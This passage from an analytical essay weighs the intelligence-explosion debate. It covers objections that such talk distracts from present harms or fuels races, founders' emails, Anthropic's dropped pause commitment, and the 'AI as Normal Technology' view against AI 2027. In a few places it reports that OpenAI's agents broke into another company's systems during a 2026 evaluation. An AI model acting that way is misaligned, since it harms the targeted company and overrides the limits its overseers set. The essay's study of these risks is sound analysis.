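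MIRI itself has largely given up on that research. In 2018 it said it would keep its new results private by default, and in late 2020 it reported that its main new line of work had largely failed. Its strategy update of January 2024 put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Soares, who became MIRI's executive director in 2015 and later its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky in 2025. They would still like to see a good superintelligence one day, but they think nobody knows how to make one safe, and they want an international agreement to stop anyone from building it. MIRI now campaigns for a treaty of this kind, which it once considered too hard to enforce.

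## What planning around an explosion may cost

MIRI is a small charity, and its misjudgments wasted some years of research. Governments, foundations and AI companies now plan around a possible explosion too, and their mistakes could do far more harm. Critics object that the idea distracts people from present harms, and that it gives companies and countries a reason to race, which makes a disaster more likely. Both objections hold even if an explosion is possible.

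### The distraction objection

In *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* (New York Times, 2016), Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, called worry about the singularity "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". She was referring mainly to sexism and racism in the algorithms that sort people into categories.

The objection returned in 2023, after leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Nature* replied with an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". O'Shaughnessy (2023) made a more careful case in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, written for the Carnegie Endowment. He granted that governments could in theory deal with both kinds of risk, but argued that limited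 attention, money and political capital often force them to choose. He also feared that belief in imminent superintelligence would make extreme measures look reasonable, such as harsher limits on China's access to chips, or licences that small companies could not afford. He thought it could also move decisions into national-security forums, where civil-rights groups are not represented.

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres go further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym covers seven overlapping ideologies, including singularitarianism. They argue that the drive to build AGI is rooted in twentieth-century eugenics, and that its supporters use the language of "safety" to avoid answering for systems that harm marginalized groups. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan asks whether the label is informative. An idea's origins can't show whether AI research will accelerate. The complaint about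 accountability is more useful because people can check it.

Together, these critics suggest that talk of an explosion reduces public concern about present harms, takes money from work on them, and pushes those harms out of the law. The evidence for each claim is different.

### Public attention

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about public concern in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They assigned people to read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI's threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The later experiments also asked how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

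The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. Even after reading about extinction, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

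The experiments measured what people thought just after reading a handful of headlines, and years of coverage may have a different effect. They also couldn't detect the most obvious kind of distraction, in which newspaper stories about extinction take space from stories about present harms, such as a faulty welfare algorithm. Nobody in the experiments missed a story about present harms because they read one about extinction.

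Existential risk seems to get only a small share of news coverage of AI risks. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) used a language model to label the risks in a large collection of news stories, and existential risk made up only about 3.5% of the labels. Philip Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) report that campaign messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilization, and that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. The claim about public attention is therefore probably wrong, but these studies don't measure effects on budgets or legislation.

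### Money

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp say that people worried about extinction receive "outsized resources". They point to the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety. That is a lot of money for a small field, but we can't show that it came at the expense of work on present harms without knowing what the donors would otherwise have funded.

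This donor might well have spent the money on global health instead. According to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to charities that GiveWell recommends. If it cared less about AI, it might buy more malaria nets rather than more audits of hiring software. Forgoing those nets would still be a cost of planning around an explosion, and perhaps a larger one than the critics have in mind.

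Funding for work on present harms has meanwhile grown. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Ten foundations have since promised $500 million over five years to give people a say in AI's future, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists early recipients, including a group that holds technology companies to account for the economic effects of their products.

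The two causes may still compete, since funding for work on present harms might have grown even faster without the alarm about extinction. As evidence that they do, O'Shaughnessy notes that companies were laying off their "responsible AI" teams in 2023 while their leaders discussed superintelligence, but the companies may simply have been cutting costs. Nobody seems to have directly measured whether concern about extinction diverts resources from present harms.

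### Law

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined which risks were covered by 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, using a language model's classification of the documents.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Weak security of AI systems | 332 | 73 |
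| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

In the collection, discrimination appears more than twice as often as AI that pursues its own goals, and privacy almost five times as often. Inequality gets little coverage, but so does AI that pursues its own goals, so it is hard to blame concern about such AI for the neglect of inequality. The collection includes bills that never passed and leaves out general laws that also apply to AI, so it is a better measure of what officials write about than of what protects people.

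State laws show a similar pattern. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 144 new laws in 2025. Only 28 put specific duties on private AI developers or users, and the two most prominent laws on frontier safety came from California and New York. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts another 109 laws by July 2026, including 14 on companion chatbots.

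Brennen also reports a loss for people worried about present harms, the "near total collapse" of broad protections against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado, for example, greatly narrowed the law it had passed in 2024. Fear of superintelligence probably did not cause this, because states passed hardly any laws about superintelligence either. A more likely cause is pressure from the Trump administration, which has tried to stop states from regulating AI. Brennen thinks this pressure may have influenced which laws states passed.

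Counting laws can miss cases where a document covers the wrong systems. O'Shaughnessy's best example is the voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023. They applied only to models more powerful than any that existed, so they largely spared the products already on sale. OpenAI's Sam Altman likewise told Congress that his proposed licences were "not for what these models are capable of today". *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) notes that the president of the European Commission echoed the extinction warning in a speech to parliament. So the objection has some force for prominent agreements and speeches, but much less for legislation as a whole.

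### Whether people have to choose

Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, answers *Nature* with a rule from safety engineering: the worse a possible failure, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Airlines have roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and Price suggests this as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. The rule is a good reply to anyone who wants to drop the subject, but it doesn't help decide how to divide a budget.

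Another reply is that the two sides disagree about less than they think. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, point out that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate choices: whether to study present or advanced AI, immediate or lasting effects, well-understood or speculative problems, and harms of every size or only the largest. For example, a biased algorithm in use today could entrench inequality for generations. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly wrote in 2019, in a passage that Price quotes, that present decisions about technology may heavily constrain future ones. The same measures, such as outside auditors and compulsory incident reports, could also catch both a biased hiring program and an AI that disobeys its developers.

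Müller and Spielkamp agree that the two kinds of work could support each other in theory. But they argue that this stops being possible once people treat extinction as categorically more important than anything happening now, because concern about extinction will then always take priority.

They are right about the singularity framing, but their argument doesn't apply to a foundation that spends $2 million of its $10 million on insurance and most of the rest on audits of hiring. The foundation has given up some audits, as it would for any other good cause, without deciding that the people they protect don't matter.

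### How a small lead can start a race

The race objection starts from the value of being first. Suppose two companies are building very powerful AI, and each can be careful or rush. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one rushes, it has a 90% chance. A careful winner has a 5% chance of causing a disaster that leaves both companies with nothing, and a winner that rushed has a 20% chance. Winning is worth 100. The table uses these illustrative numbers to show a company's average result for two possible values of coming second.

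| This company | Its rival | Second place worth 0 | Second place worth 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 47.5 | 85.5 |
| Rushes | Careful | 72.0 | 79.6 |
| Careful | Rushes | 9.5 | 67.1 |
| Rushes | Rushes | 40.0 | 72.0 |

If second place is worth nothing, each company does better by rushing whatever its rival does, so both rush. Each then averages 40, and the chance of disaster is 20%, compared with 47.5 and 5% if both were careful. If second place is worth 80, a company does best to be careful if it expects its rival to be careful, and to rush if it expects its rival to rush. The companies therefore need some way to trust each other, but neither gains by breaking an agreement that the other keeps.

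The prospect of an intelligence explosion gives AI companies a reason to think that second place is worth very little. At today's pace, a company three months ahead has a lead of three months' progress. If it reaches a tenfold speed-up first, it will achieve in the next three months what would otherwise take two and a half years. Companies act on what they believe second place is worth, so a mistaken belief that the lead will be decisive causes the same race as a correct one. Belief in an explosion could therefore help cause the careless development that believers fear.

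Rivals who expect to lose might also attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a country close to sole control of superintelligence would provoke others to sabotage its AI projects, by hacking them or, in the extreme case, bombing its data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and hope it will deter any country from trying to dominate the rest.

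Deterrence of this kind would make rushing less attractive only if countries can tell how far their rivals have got. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but a software-driven explosion would take place inside existing data centres, so a nervous government might strike too early or fail to notice the explosion in time to respond.

### What the founders wrote

Several founders of the leading AI companies feared the technology before they built it. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Shane Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Legg is a co-founder of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014.

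The following May, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. In the email, which is included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he added that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In the fuller text in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit so that the technology would belong to the world.

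OpenAI grew out of this exchange. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that Musk later wrote that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". Altman and Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that Musk told them to announce $1 billion, "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". OpenAI says it realized in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing power.

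The founders soon began to fear one another. In 2017, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever warned Musk that the planned structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. In a message included in *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, they reminded him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that he had worried that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis could create one.

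Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's own pace later left to found Anthropic. Both companies began partly as attempts to keep someone else from leading AI development badly, and each became another strong competitor. The emails are good evidence that the fear was sincere, since the founders wrote them in private. It is harder to say how much the two companies sped up AI. Google had plenty of reasons to build AI without competition from OpenAI, but OpenAI's release of ChatGPT set off much of the investment that followed.

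### The race with China

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the same reasoning in American policy. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, three ideas spread among officials: that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever reached it first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage". The Biden administration, which had already restricted China's access to advanced chips, came to see those limits as a way to keep China from reaching AGI first.

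Two essays from 2024 argued that democracies should stay ahead of their rivals in AI. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted an intelligence explosion and warned that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He wanted a trillion dollars' worth of computing and power plants to beat China. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (unrelated to the 2025 critique of Kurzweil), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed an "entente" in which democracies would scale up AI quickly, deny key chips to their rivals, and offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits if they became liberal democracies.

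Aschenbrenner also had a safety argument for racing, which was that a country needs a lead of more than a month to be able to slow down when the work becomes dangerous. This makes sense only if the leader is willing to give up part of its lead. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the developers are unwilling to do so. In a passage that Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes, they believe they must keep going "or they will catastrophically lose to China".

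China may not be racing to build AGI or superintelligence. Its main AI plan mentions neither and is mostly about spreading AI through ordinary industries. Transformer reports that the government has made no concerted move to gather computing power for such a project. Chinese officials compare AI to electricity or the steam engine, which several countries can benefit from at once. In the table's terms, they seem to think second place is worth a good deal. However, published plans may leave things out, and the heads of some Chinese AI companies say they are aiming for AGI. A shortage of chips may also have made it impractical for China to concentrate everything on scaling up AI.

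If American leaders have misread China, racing could make their mistaken view come true. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai where a Chinese participant complained that American talk of "global dominance" made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

Companies and governments would compete over AI even if nobody believed in an explosion. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI under President Trump, has called imminent AGI "a distraction", but the administration still describes AI as a race. To its officials, winning means that the world uses American technology. Belief in an explosion makes the competition more dangerous because it gives companies and governments a reason to think that they must not come second.

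### Anthropic's bet

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company that warns about an explosion while building the technology that might cause one. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it argued that some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need access to them. It has also argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, companies that care about safety should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to others. Altman reasoned in much the same way in 2015, though he had different rivals in mind.

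In 2023, the company promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, published a statement on November 18, 2026, calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading the next day. The signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organizers also cite the February decision. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of computer scientist Judea Pearl, psychologist Steven Pinker and physicist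 Max Tegmark. Some signers think AI is moving far too fast, and others want it to go faster.

Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would achieve little. In the left-hand column of the table, a company that is careful while its rival rushes does worst. But any AI company can say that a less careful rival would take its place, and outsiders can't easily test this claim. A binding promise to pause would have been one way to tell a careful company from the rest. Anthropic could still have kept a narrower promise, to pause if its main rivals did too, without falling behind.

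Some people inside the companies do seem to want a way to slow down. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic put their names to Chan and colleagues' paper, which calls for ways to pause or slow the automation of AI research. An outside body that could make every company slow down at once would remove the main excuse for continuing.

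### Who profits from talk of an explosion

*Nature*'s editorial also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Müller and Spielkamp add that extinction is a convenient worry for a company. Its profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't, whereas fixing a biased product costs money now.

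Some evidence supports this charge. Transformer cites a *New Yorker* report that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". Soon after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly grew to manage more than $1.5 billion. Anthropic had a share sale coming when METR's assessment appeared, and Salvaggio notes that the company was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

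*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) questions the sincerity of the executives who signed the extinction statement. It argues that if they believed present AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once. But someone who expects rivals to continue could believe in the danger and still see no point in stopping alone. The founders' private emails suggest that at least some of them thought this way before they had anything to sell.

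Other companies profit when people believe the opposite. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called export controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign against a California bill that would have required safety tests, warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Because companies can profit from either view, a speaker's financial interest is little evidence of whether an explosion is coming.

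Buyers of Anthropic's shares should give less weight to its own figures for how much AI speeds up its staff than to measurements that outsiders can check. It also matters whom a proposal would burden. Altman's proposed licences would have spared OpenAI's existing products, and O'Shaughnessy expected licensing to hurt small companies most. The compulsory incident reports and powers to pause research that Chan and colleagues want would fall mainly on the leading companies, including those that employ some of the signers.

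The same caution applies to the groups that check the companies. Redwood Research, which helped investigate a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. So far, Coefficient Giving's money has come mostly from a Facebook fortune. But The Next Web reports an estimate that OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff hold about $370 billion for philanthropy, nearly all of which depends on the value of the two companies. If safety groups come to rely on that money, a fall in AI shares would cut their budgets, giving them a financial stake in the success of the companies they check.

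## The rival view that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the most complete picture of AI's future without an intelligence explosion. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also count as "normal", and expect it to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. But they expect this to take decades, and they think people can stay in control of AI throughout without drastic new laws or scientific breakthroughs. They call this the median outcome and give no probabilities.

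### Why adoption is slow

In their account, a technology changes the world in four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people begin to use the products, and organizations eventually rearrange their work around them. Faster AI research speeds up the first stage much more than the others.

Their main historical example is the electric factory. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric one and gained little. The gains came once they saw that electricity could go wherever a machine needed it, and rebuilt their factories around the production line. They also had to change how they hired, trained and managed workers. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, the benefits had hardly begun to appear in productivity figures.

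Suppose an AI company trains a model that can diagnose illnesses from scans and medical records as well as a specialist can. The table shows what happens from then until hospitals have reorganized around the model. The times are illustrative.

| Stage | What has to happen | Years | Years if AI research runs ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers train the model | 2 | 0.2 |
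| Product | A company connects it to hospital records, tests it on patients and gets approval | 3 | 3 |
| Early use | Doctors try it as a second opinion and learn where it fails | 5 | 5 |
| Adaptation | Hospitals change who does what, medical schools change their courses, and courts settle who is liable for mistakes | 15 | 15 |
| Total | | 25 | 23.2 |

A tenfold speed-up in AI research would count as an intelligence explosion, but in this example the hospital is reorganized less than two years sooner.

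The later stages are slow for reasons that have little to do with the model's ability. Hospitals can't let it learn from fatal mistakes. The program AlphaZero learned chess in only hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads. Hospital staff also know many things that nobody has written down, and privacy rules limit how far hospitals can pool their records. If the model designed a drug instead, the clinical trials alone could take 10 to 15 years.

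Test scores also don't show whether a system's failures are predictable, which a hospital needs to know. A system that scores 70% might always get the same 70% of cases right, so that doctors could safely hand those over, or it might fail unpredictably on any case, three times in ten. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan reported that the accuracy of leading companies' models had risen sharply over about two years, while their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

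The adoption figures so far can be read as supporting either view. Within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer cost far more and that many people use AI only lightly. In a 2025 post on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they cite a survey that predates every model now in use. It found that 12% of American doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

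They also point out that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered slower "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users tried one on any given day. But they report that use jumped when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Part of the barrier had been having to select a model from a menu, which a product update quickly made unnecessary.

The table has a similar weakness, because it depends on the assumption that existing hospitals have to adapt. A new company could build a clinic around AI, and patients can describe their symptoms to a chatbot without waiting for a hospital to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably still right about much of the economy, where laws, liability and physical tests determine how quickly AI is adopted. But their estimate of "decades" is based on a few earlier technologies, and AI differs from all of them in that it might do some of the adapting itself.

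### Whether ability brings power

Slow adoption would delay AI's benefits but wouldn't by itself keep people safe. Narayanan and Kapoor base their case for safety on a different argument about power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment.

People today have nearly the same brains as prehistoric people but far more power, because they have better tools and more knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think AI acting alone should be compared with people using AI, and they expect people to do well in that comparison. Chess rewards fast calculation, but they think few important tasks do. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because they think people are already close to the best possible performance at both.

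Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's abilities may keep growing indefinitely, but want to keep those abilities from turning into power. People who fear superintelligence mostly think this is hopeless, so they try to give AI good goals. Narayanan said in 2026 that a world where AI systems owned companies and fired people would already be dystopian, whatever the systems' goals. He would rather use law and politics to prevent it.

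This is a good argument against treating such a future as inevitable, but it assumes that people will refuse to hand over power even when doing so would be profitable, and that AI will have only the power people give it. In their 2025 post, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that keeping AI under control without first giving it the right goals "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The following July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. Nobody had adopted those agents, so the incident also counts against the claim that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it.

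### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare for AI's dangers mainly by building resilience, which is society's ability to absorb harm, recover and adapt. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they suggest that governments could pay experts to find security flaws in the software of schools, hospitals and power grids, as well as that of technology companies. Governments could also track dangerous materials and require firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

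They oppose the alternative, nonproliferation, which would keep the most capable AI out of most people's hands. Nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent, and they estimate that models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would therefore have to keep adding restrictions, first licensing new models, then restricting downloadable ones, and perhaps eventually controlling where researchers may work. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, the restrictions would fail, and society would have few other defences.

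Narayanan and Kapoor also fear the concentration of control that such a policy would require. In the 1990s, the US government restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping. But the two don't oppose every restriction. They regard export controls on chips as modest, and think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

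Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their argument about adoption doesn't apply to attackers, who don't have to wait for any organization to reorganize. The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), is persuaded by their view of the economy but thinks AI's risks may justify stopping companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that software for finding security flaws surpassed unaided humans years ago, and defenders benefited because they had it too. They concede that the early internet had a painful period when teenagers could bring down major websites.

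Resilience may take too long to build, and the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves predict would make this problem worse. If a hospital takes 15 years to reorganize around AI, it may also be slow to defend itself against AI. And if progress became ten times as fast, restrictions that gave defenders a few more months would be much more valuable than Narayanan and Kapoor allow, provided that defenders could use the time.

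### A decisive year inside one company

*AI 2027*, the scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, came out two weeks before "AI as Normal Technology". In it, a fictional American company uses AI agents to do AI research, and each generation of agents helps build the next. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) describes how, within two years, the agents are better than people at virtually every task and the United States and China are in an arms race that includes espionage. The reader can choose between two endings.

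The intelligence explosion scenario does not require hospitals to adopt AI. In the table above, the diagnostic model would still be waiting for approval when the company's agents overtook its researchers. An AI company avoids most of the table's delays when it uses AI for its own research, because it is both the maker and the first user. It needs no regulator's approval, it already has the computers and the code, and a failed experiment wastes money but doesn't kill anyone.

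Someone could therefore accept every number in the table and still expect the *AI 2027* scenario. The adoption argument shows that the wider economy would change slowly, which matters a great deal to someone considering a career in radiology. But it is much less help in judging whether a company or government could gain dangerous power from AI before the economy had adapted. To address that question, Narayanan and Kapoor need their other claim, that abilities developed in a laboratory run into limits outside it.

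Dean Ball describes a possibility between the two in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. Automated research might make AI's abilities improve much faster while most of the public and most policymakers hardly notice. Commentators would then say that the promised revolution had not arrived.

### What the two sides agree on

In July 2025, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, attended a two-day workshop with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They looked for near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed, but couldn't find any. Carlini then organized a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published that November.

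Much of the agreement depends on the statement's definition of "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides accept that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it that soon, because they think it would have to learn from long experience in the real world, which a company can't speed up in a laboratory. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033, all later than their estimates when they published *AI 2027*. By November 2026 the AI Futures Project again expected an intelligence explosion in 2027.

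Both sides want companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test their models, and governments to employ people who understand the technology. They agree that nobody has solved the problem of making AI reliably share human aims, and that people should therefore treat every system as possibly misaligned and not give it control of nuclear weapons or data centres. They also agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect an explosion, so their support for watching is good evidence that it makes sense on either view. A foundation could therefore fund the tracking of automated research without first deciding which side is right.

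The statement's shared forecasts are already partly wrong. Both sides thought that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which solves open problems using mathematical arguments from an internal model. If mathematics counts as science, both sides were too cautious by more than two years.

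### Automated research in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor now give recursive self-improvement more attention than they did at first. They wrote little about it in their original essay, and in 2025 they explained that they did not consider it central, because improving a system's design can't remove obstacles outside the system. But they added that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan said the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, and named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause.

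He still doubts that it would have the consequences people expect. He argues that self-improving AI, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy and superintelligence are four different things, and that none guarantees the others. A company might announce that its AI had built its own successor when the AI had only tried many small changes and kept the ones that worked. That would fall far short of replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve AI. Narayanan expects self-improvement to make AI much faster and more efficient, since a computer can measure both, but not to make it creative. He thinks today's models could transform the economy, given a couple of decades of adoption.

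Jack Clark of Anthropic expects the same event to have far larger effects. In a May 2026 lecture published on the Import AI website, he said that an AI system able to develop its own successor could start a process that "would utterly transform the economy and the broader world".

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), from Narayanan and Kapoor's own group, gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to try to answer the questions behind unpublished AI papers. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers rejected both of the papers the agents produced. The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims on the first day and left more than half of one budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. Two papers are a very small sample, and the group has a well-known position to defend. Kapoor and Narayanan say so in AI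 as Normal Technology, and they recruited some collaborators who disagree with them.

They cautiously conclude from the result that open-ended research could become a bottleneck if it stays hard for AI. Even a hundredfold gain in the rest of the work might then achieve little.

Narayanan makes a similar point about programmers. Writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of their job, and the rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. Even if coding became instantaneous, the whole job would be only 1.5 times as fast. If Kwa of METR is right that coding agents have more than doubled the output of AI researchers, either coding was a larger part of their work or AI has begun to speed up the rest.

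The solved mathematics problems are harder for Narayanan to explain. In July, he said that AI seemed nowhere near making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, except possibly in narrow areas such as the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035. Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI.

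The proof fits Narayanan's division between tasks with checkable results and tasks without, but a proof checker doesn't supply the ideas for a proof. The proof suggests that, where results can be checked, AI can get much further into creative work than he expected in July. It doesn't show that AI can choose a good research question when nobody can score the answer.

Success in mathematics has also not spread evenly to the work that matters most for self-improvement. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that by August there was clear acceleration in the discovery of mathematical results and security flaws, but none in public records of algorithmic progress, such as contests to train small AI models quickly. METR called this "somewhat of a puzzle". Companies may keep their best improvements private, and METR's later assessment of Anthropic did find faster progress inside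 the company.

### Observations that would favour each view

Some evidence cited in this debate doesn't favor either side, because both predicted it. Both expected AI to reach expert level on most existing tests within a few years and to keep failing at simple errands, such as booking a flight. The observations in the table are more useful for telling the two views apart.

| Observation | View it favours | Position in late 2026 |
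|---|---|---|
| AI research speeds up, then stalls for lack of experiments, data or judgment | Normal technology | It has sped up at Anthropic and has not stalled |
| Reliability improves much more slowly than ability | Normal technology | True in Narayanan's tests |
| Agents do open-ended research that experts accept | *AI 2027* | Not in the two cases that Kirgis and colleagues tried |
| Progress speeds up in work that nobody can easily check | *AI 2027* | Little sign of it |
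| AI improves AI research methods much faster than people did | *AI 2027* | Not in public records |
| AI gains serious power before most organizations adopt it | *AI 2027* | One break-in, but no lasting control |

Narayanan and Kapoor have the better record on the economy. In May 2026, Thompson found that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. Narayanan adds that the number of radiologists has grown since Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that AI would soon replace them.

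But these figures are weak evidence for or against the scenario in *AI 2027*, where the economy also looks fairly ordinary until late. Evidence about a self-improvement loop has to come from inside the AI companies, which decide how much of it to disclose.

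## Which present measures depend on the idea

Chan and colleagues don't want to leave that decision to the companies. In their September 2026 paper, they ask governments to find out how far AI has automated AI research, develop ways of slowing it down, and prepare the public for the results. Some of these measures would be worthwhile even if AI never sped up its own development, while others make sense only if an intelligence explosion comes.

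### What Chan and colleagues propose

Besides Hinton and Bengio, the paper's 22 authors include Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning; Hilary Greaves, the philosopher who described complex cluelessness; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark of Anthropic. No author lists Google as an affiliation. The paper presents most of its measures as things governments "should consider", which probably made it easier for such a varied group to agree.

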